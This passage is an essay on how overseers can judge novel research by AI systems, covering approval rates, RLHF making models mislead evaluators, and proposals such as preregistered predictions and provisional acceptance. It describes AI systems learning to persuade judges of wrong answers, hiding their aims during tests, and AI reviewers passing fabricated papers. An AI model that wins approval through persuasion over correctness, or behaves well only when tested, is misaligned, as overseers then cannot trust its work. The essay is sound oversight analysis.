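Overseers could loosen their standards to reject correct work less often, but they would then approve more errors. Training on approval makes this worse, because a system can earn approval by being convincing as well as by being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. People with only a few minutes per answer judged the work of models before and after the models had this training.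 The judges' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent on question answering and from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent on programming. They also approved wrong answers substantially more often.

An overseer with a week and a laboratory would do better than these evaluators. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that if reviewers still miss some kinds of mistake, training will remove the mistakes they catch and leave mostly ones they cannot see.

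How strict overseers should be depends on how much of the work is correct. Suppose AI systems submit 1,000 results in a new framework. Strict overseers approve 30 per cent of the correct results and 1 per cent of the wrong ones, while lenient overseers approve 90 per cent of the correct results and 10 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Right, approved | Right, rejected | Wrong, approved | Share of approved results that are right |
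|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 right, strict judges | 6 | 14 | 10 | 38% |
| 20 right, lenient judges | 18 | 2 | 98 | 16% |
| 500 right, strict judges | 150 | 350 | 5 | 97% |
| 500 right, lenient judges | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| 500 right, strict judges, but 20% of wrong work now passes | 150 | 350 | 100 | 60% |

If only 20 results are right, lenient judges accept about seven more errors for every extra correct result. If 500 are right, they accept about seven more correct results for every extra error. The strict judges are equally biased against the new framework in both cases, but their strictness is sensible only in the first. Human scientists mostly face something like the first case, since most new theories are wrong. Judges who learned their habits from human science could be far too strict with a system that is right half the time.

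In the last row, the AI system has learned to please the judges. They still reject 350 correct results and now approve 100 wrong ones. Their bias against new concepts therefore does not protect them from persuasive errors.

If approvals rise from 155 to 250, the judges cannot tell from that increase alone whether the work has improved or the system has become more persuasive. They could find out by thoroughly testing a random sample of results, including some they rejected. Among 50 rejected results, they would expect to find about one correct result or none if 20 of the 1,000 were correct, but about 21 if 500 were. Few institutions check their rejections this way, although it is the most direct way to measure false rejection.

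### Four views on checking work

The best-known arguments about how well people can check research done by AI come from the debate over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that people have a good record of judging work they can check by experiment or formal proof. They are much worse at judging what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts about the distant future, where they can only think and argue. Carlsmith would therefore first automate research that experiments can check, then use it to develop better ways of checking the rest.

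On this view, new concepts are not the main problem. Carlsmith points out that relativity was a great conceptual advance but not conceptual research in his sense, because physicists could test its predictions. This is a useful correction to the worry about overseers, but it does little to address how long tests may take to favor a better theory. Copernicus's system was testable too, but for more than sixty years it was no more accurate than Ptolemy's. Carlsmith's proposal also concerns AI systems about as good as the best human experts, whose work should be much easier to check than superhuman science.

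Early results support the advice to start with measurable problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI systems work on ten alignment failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. The paper warns that success on these problems may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, notes that science has repeatedly found truths nobody knew before. Hubinger credits this mostly to practical results, to scientists who care about a problem and share what they find, and to markets, and gives peer review much less credit because people who write to satisfy reviewers can produce impressive results that do not hold up. If this is right, an overseer who acts mainly as a reviewer relies on one of science's weakest tools.

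Markets could help with new frameworks because they reward people before the final result arrives. An investor who sees promise in an unpopular idea can profit by backing it early. But investors trained in the old paradigm may undervalue the idea, and a market still needs an eventual outcome to show who was right.

Alignment researcher John Wentworth is more pessimistic. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that most household goods have flaws their owners would have paid to avoid, and that the flaws persist because buyers don't know what to look for. Overseers of AI research would be in the same position. The problem is worse for new concepts, since someone who has not learned a framework cannot know which of its details matter. But ignorant buyers mostly accept bad products, so the argument gives more reason to fear that overseers would accept bad research than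 that they would reject good research.

One commenter replied that people gain enormously from relying on others' work, even when it is imperfect. For example, a refrigerator with a poor shelf is still better than one its owner could build. This is convincing for refrigerators, which keep food cold whether or not the buyer understands them, but less reassuring for safety arguments, because a single hidden flaw can make them worthless.

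Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, thinks that recognising good work is usually easier than producing it, just as reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one. Wentworth offered a counterexample from computer science: anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will. Christiano answered that a customer who can't tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. He also argued that a flaw may be hard to find but easy to confirm once somebody points it out, so AI systems can search for flaws.

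Sending work back guards against errors, but with a new framework it also means rejecting whatever the overseer cannot follow. This does little harm if the system can prove the same result in familiar terms. If the new concepts are essential, the overseer will keep returning correct work, and a system trained on those verdicts will learn to avoid producing it. Christiano's policy therefore reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. That is probably the right tradeoff when an error could be catastrophic, but a poor one when the stakes are low, as with a new theory of glaciers.

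### Replies to Kuhn that need time or good faith

Geologists took more than fifty years to accept that continents move, and science continued despite the delay. Some overseers can also wait, but those deciding whether to release a new AI system may not be able to. Bowkis and colleagues argue that scientists usually correct bad judgements by building on them and seeing what fails, whereas an overconfident safety assessment could lead to catastrophe before anyone finds the mistake. An account of agreement based on dominance is little help to these overseers, because a theory may need decades to satisfy every standard.

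A superhuman author can also outargue the judge. Suppose a Bayesian sceptic gives a theory a 1 per cent chance of being true. A result that is 50 times more likely if the theory is true than if it is false will raise that to about 34 per cent. But if the author could produce an equally convincing report 20 per cent of the time when the theory is false, the report is at most 5 times more likely if the theory is true, and the probability rises to no more than 5 per cent. A judge who knows that the author is very persuasive should therefore give less weight to any report they cannot check.

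This weakens Friedman's reply to Kuhn. Einstein led physicists to general relativity by steps they could understand, but a skilled author could lead readers to a false theory by steps that are just as easy to follow. Laudan's advice to judge one change at a time holds up better, because an overseer can check each step by standards that are not yet in dispute. Long chains of steps are still risky, for the reason McKenzie gave when he defended the geologists who doubted rock magnetism.

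Overseers should apply Davidson's principle of charity to odd sentences, but they should not assume that the author is honest. Carlsmith notes that people who judge a colleague's research often have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do it well, and that such evidence may be harder to get for AI. Developers can look for it by testing how a system behaves on problems with known answers and by examining its internal workings. But a system that was deliberately hiding its aims could also behave well in the tests.

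Lakatos's emphasis on novel predictions remains the most useful to overseers. Halley's comet would have returned no matter how well Halley argued, and a dishonest author could not have made it return. But it returned 53 years after he published his prediction, so overseers need predictions they can test sooner. Galison's trading zones also remain useful, since two groups can test a material together without agreeing on why it works.

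### Tests chosen in advance

To use novel predictions, an overseer can decide, before reading the AI system's argument, which results would count for or against it. The best tests concern something that the old theory predicts differently, the AI system cannot look up or influence, and someone else can measure. Journals already do something similar with registered reports, which they accept for publication before the results exist.

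The overseer needs to record every prediction, because a system with a false theory could look impressive if it reported only its successes. If it made 20 independent predictions that each had a 10 per cent chance of coming true by luck, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 88 per cent.

This remedy reduces both false rejection and false acceptance, so it should come first wherever it is possible. It does not help when a framework makes the same predictions as its rival, or when nobody can yet measure what it predicts. It is also weakest for the claims that worry Bowkis and colleagues most, because researchers can't safely give a powerful AI system the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does. They have to test something else and judge how relevant that test is.

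### Teaching the overseers

If Kuhn was right that people can learn a new framework as they would a second language, some overseers could do so before judging work in it. Weak evidence from chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions suggests that this can work.

Overseers will often learn a new framework from the AI system whose work they are reviewing, so they may come to find its arguments natural without learning to notice when they fail. A good test would mix correct results with versions that contain deliberate errors, and require overseers to tell them apart without the system's help. Someone other than the system would have to plant the errors and know which results are correct.

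Training overseers also takes people and years. Jedlička warns that if AI takes over the work of doctoral students and other junior researchers, scientists may lose the way they pass on judgement and unwritten skills. Institutions that want competent overseers in twenty years may have to pay people to do research that machines could do faster.

### AI judges

An AI system that has mastered the new framework could judge work in it without years of retraining, but AI judges can be unreliable. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of papers that AI agents had fabricated without doing any research. Some reviewers noted problems with the papers' integrity and still gave them passing scores. AI judges also don't necessarily favour novel work. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, also cited by Liu and colleagues, human judges were more likely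 to select the proposals that people rated as more novel, but OpenAI's GPT-4o was not.

Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 20 per cent of errors, all three will miss 0.8 per cent of errors if their mistakes are independent, but 20 per cent if they always miss the same ones. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that systems built on the same models and data share blind spots, so one system's check on another does more to repeat its judgement than to test it.

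*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) would require human judgement in peer review. AI would do only mechanical checks, which reviewers would disclose. A named person would be accountable for every recommendation, but the decision would still be left to people whose standards may be out of date.

Christiano's point about flaws leads to a better division of labour. AI judges can search for specific errors, and people or experiments can confirm them. An AI judge can also defend a result that human reviewers rejected by identifying the exact step they misread. In both cases, the judge's opinion counts only as far as someone can check the reason for it.

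Judges of either kind do better when they can see how the work was done. In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, auditors looking for hidden flaws in AI research were right 53.7 per cent of the time when they had only the paper, and 81.5 per cent when they also had records of the work. *Recursive Oversight Decomposition* proposes that overseers examine how a claim breaks down into pieces of evidence instead of judging only the final output, and suggests experiments in mathematics and biology to test the idea.

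Bowkis and colleagues doubt that breaking a problem down is enough. Some pieces will still be hard to judge, and someone has to combine the results. If ten papers all support a safety claim but rest on the same mistaken assumption, an overseer who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident in the claim.

### Provisional acceptance

Instead of accepting or rejecting a result, an overseer could mark it as unresolved, much as William Thomson wanted Maxwell's paper printed with a warning. The overseer would keep the result available and let people work on it, but forbid anyone to rely on it for irreversible decisions.

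If developers treat an "unresolved" label as a failure during training, the system will still learn to avoid new concepts. They could instead leave unresolved results out of the reward until someone has tested them. They would then have to limit how much unresolved work the system may submit, or the system could overwhelm its overseers with claims that nobody can assess.

Overseers should decide how far to trust a provisional result based on what would happen if it were wrong. A chemist can use a strange new theory to make one gram of a catalyst and throw the catalyst away if it doesn't work. Releasing an engineered organism, or giving an AI system control of important infrastructure, may be impossible to reverse. For those decisions, overseers should demand strong evidence, even if that means rejecting some correct work.

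Using a provisional result may be reversible at first but become harder to undo as other researchers build on it. Jeannot warns that developers may train the next generation of AI systems on the result, so that a mistake shapes later hypotheses and experiments. Overseers would therefore need to record which work depends on each provisional result and keep unresolved results out of training data until someone has tested them.
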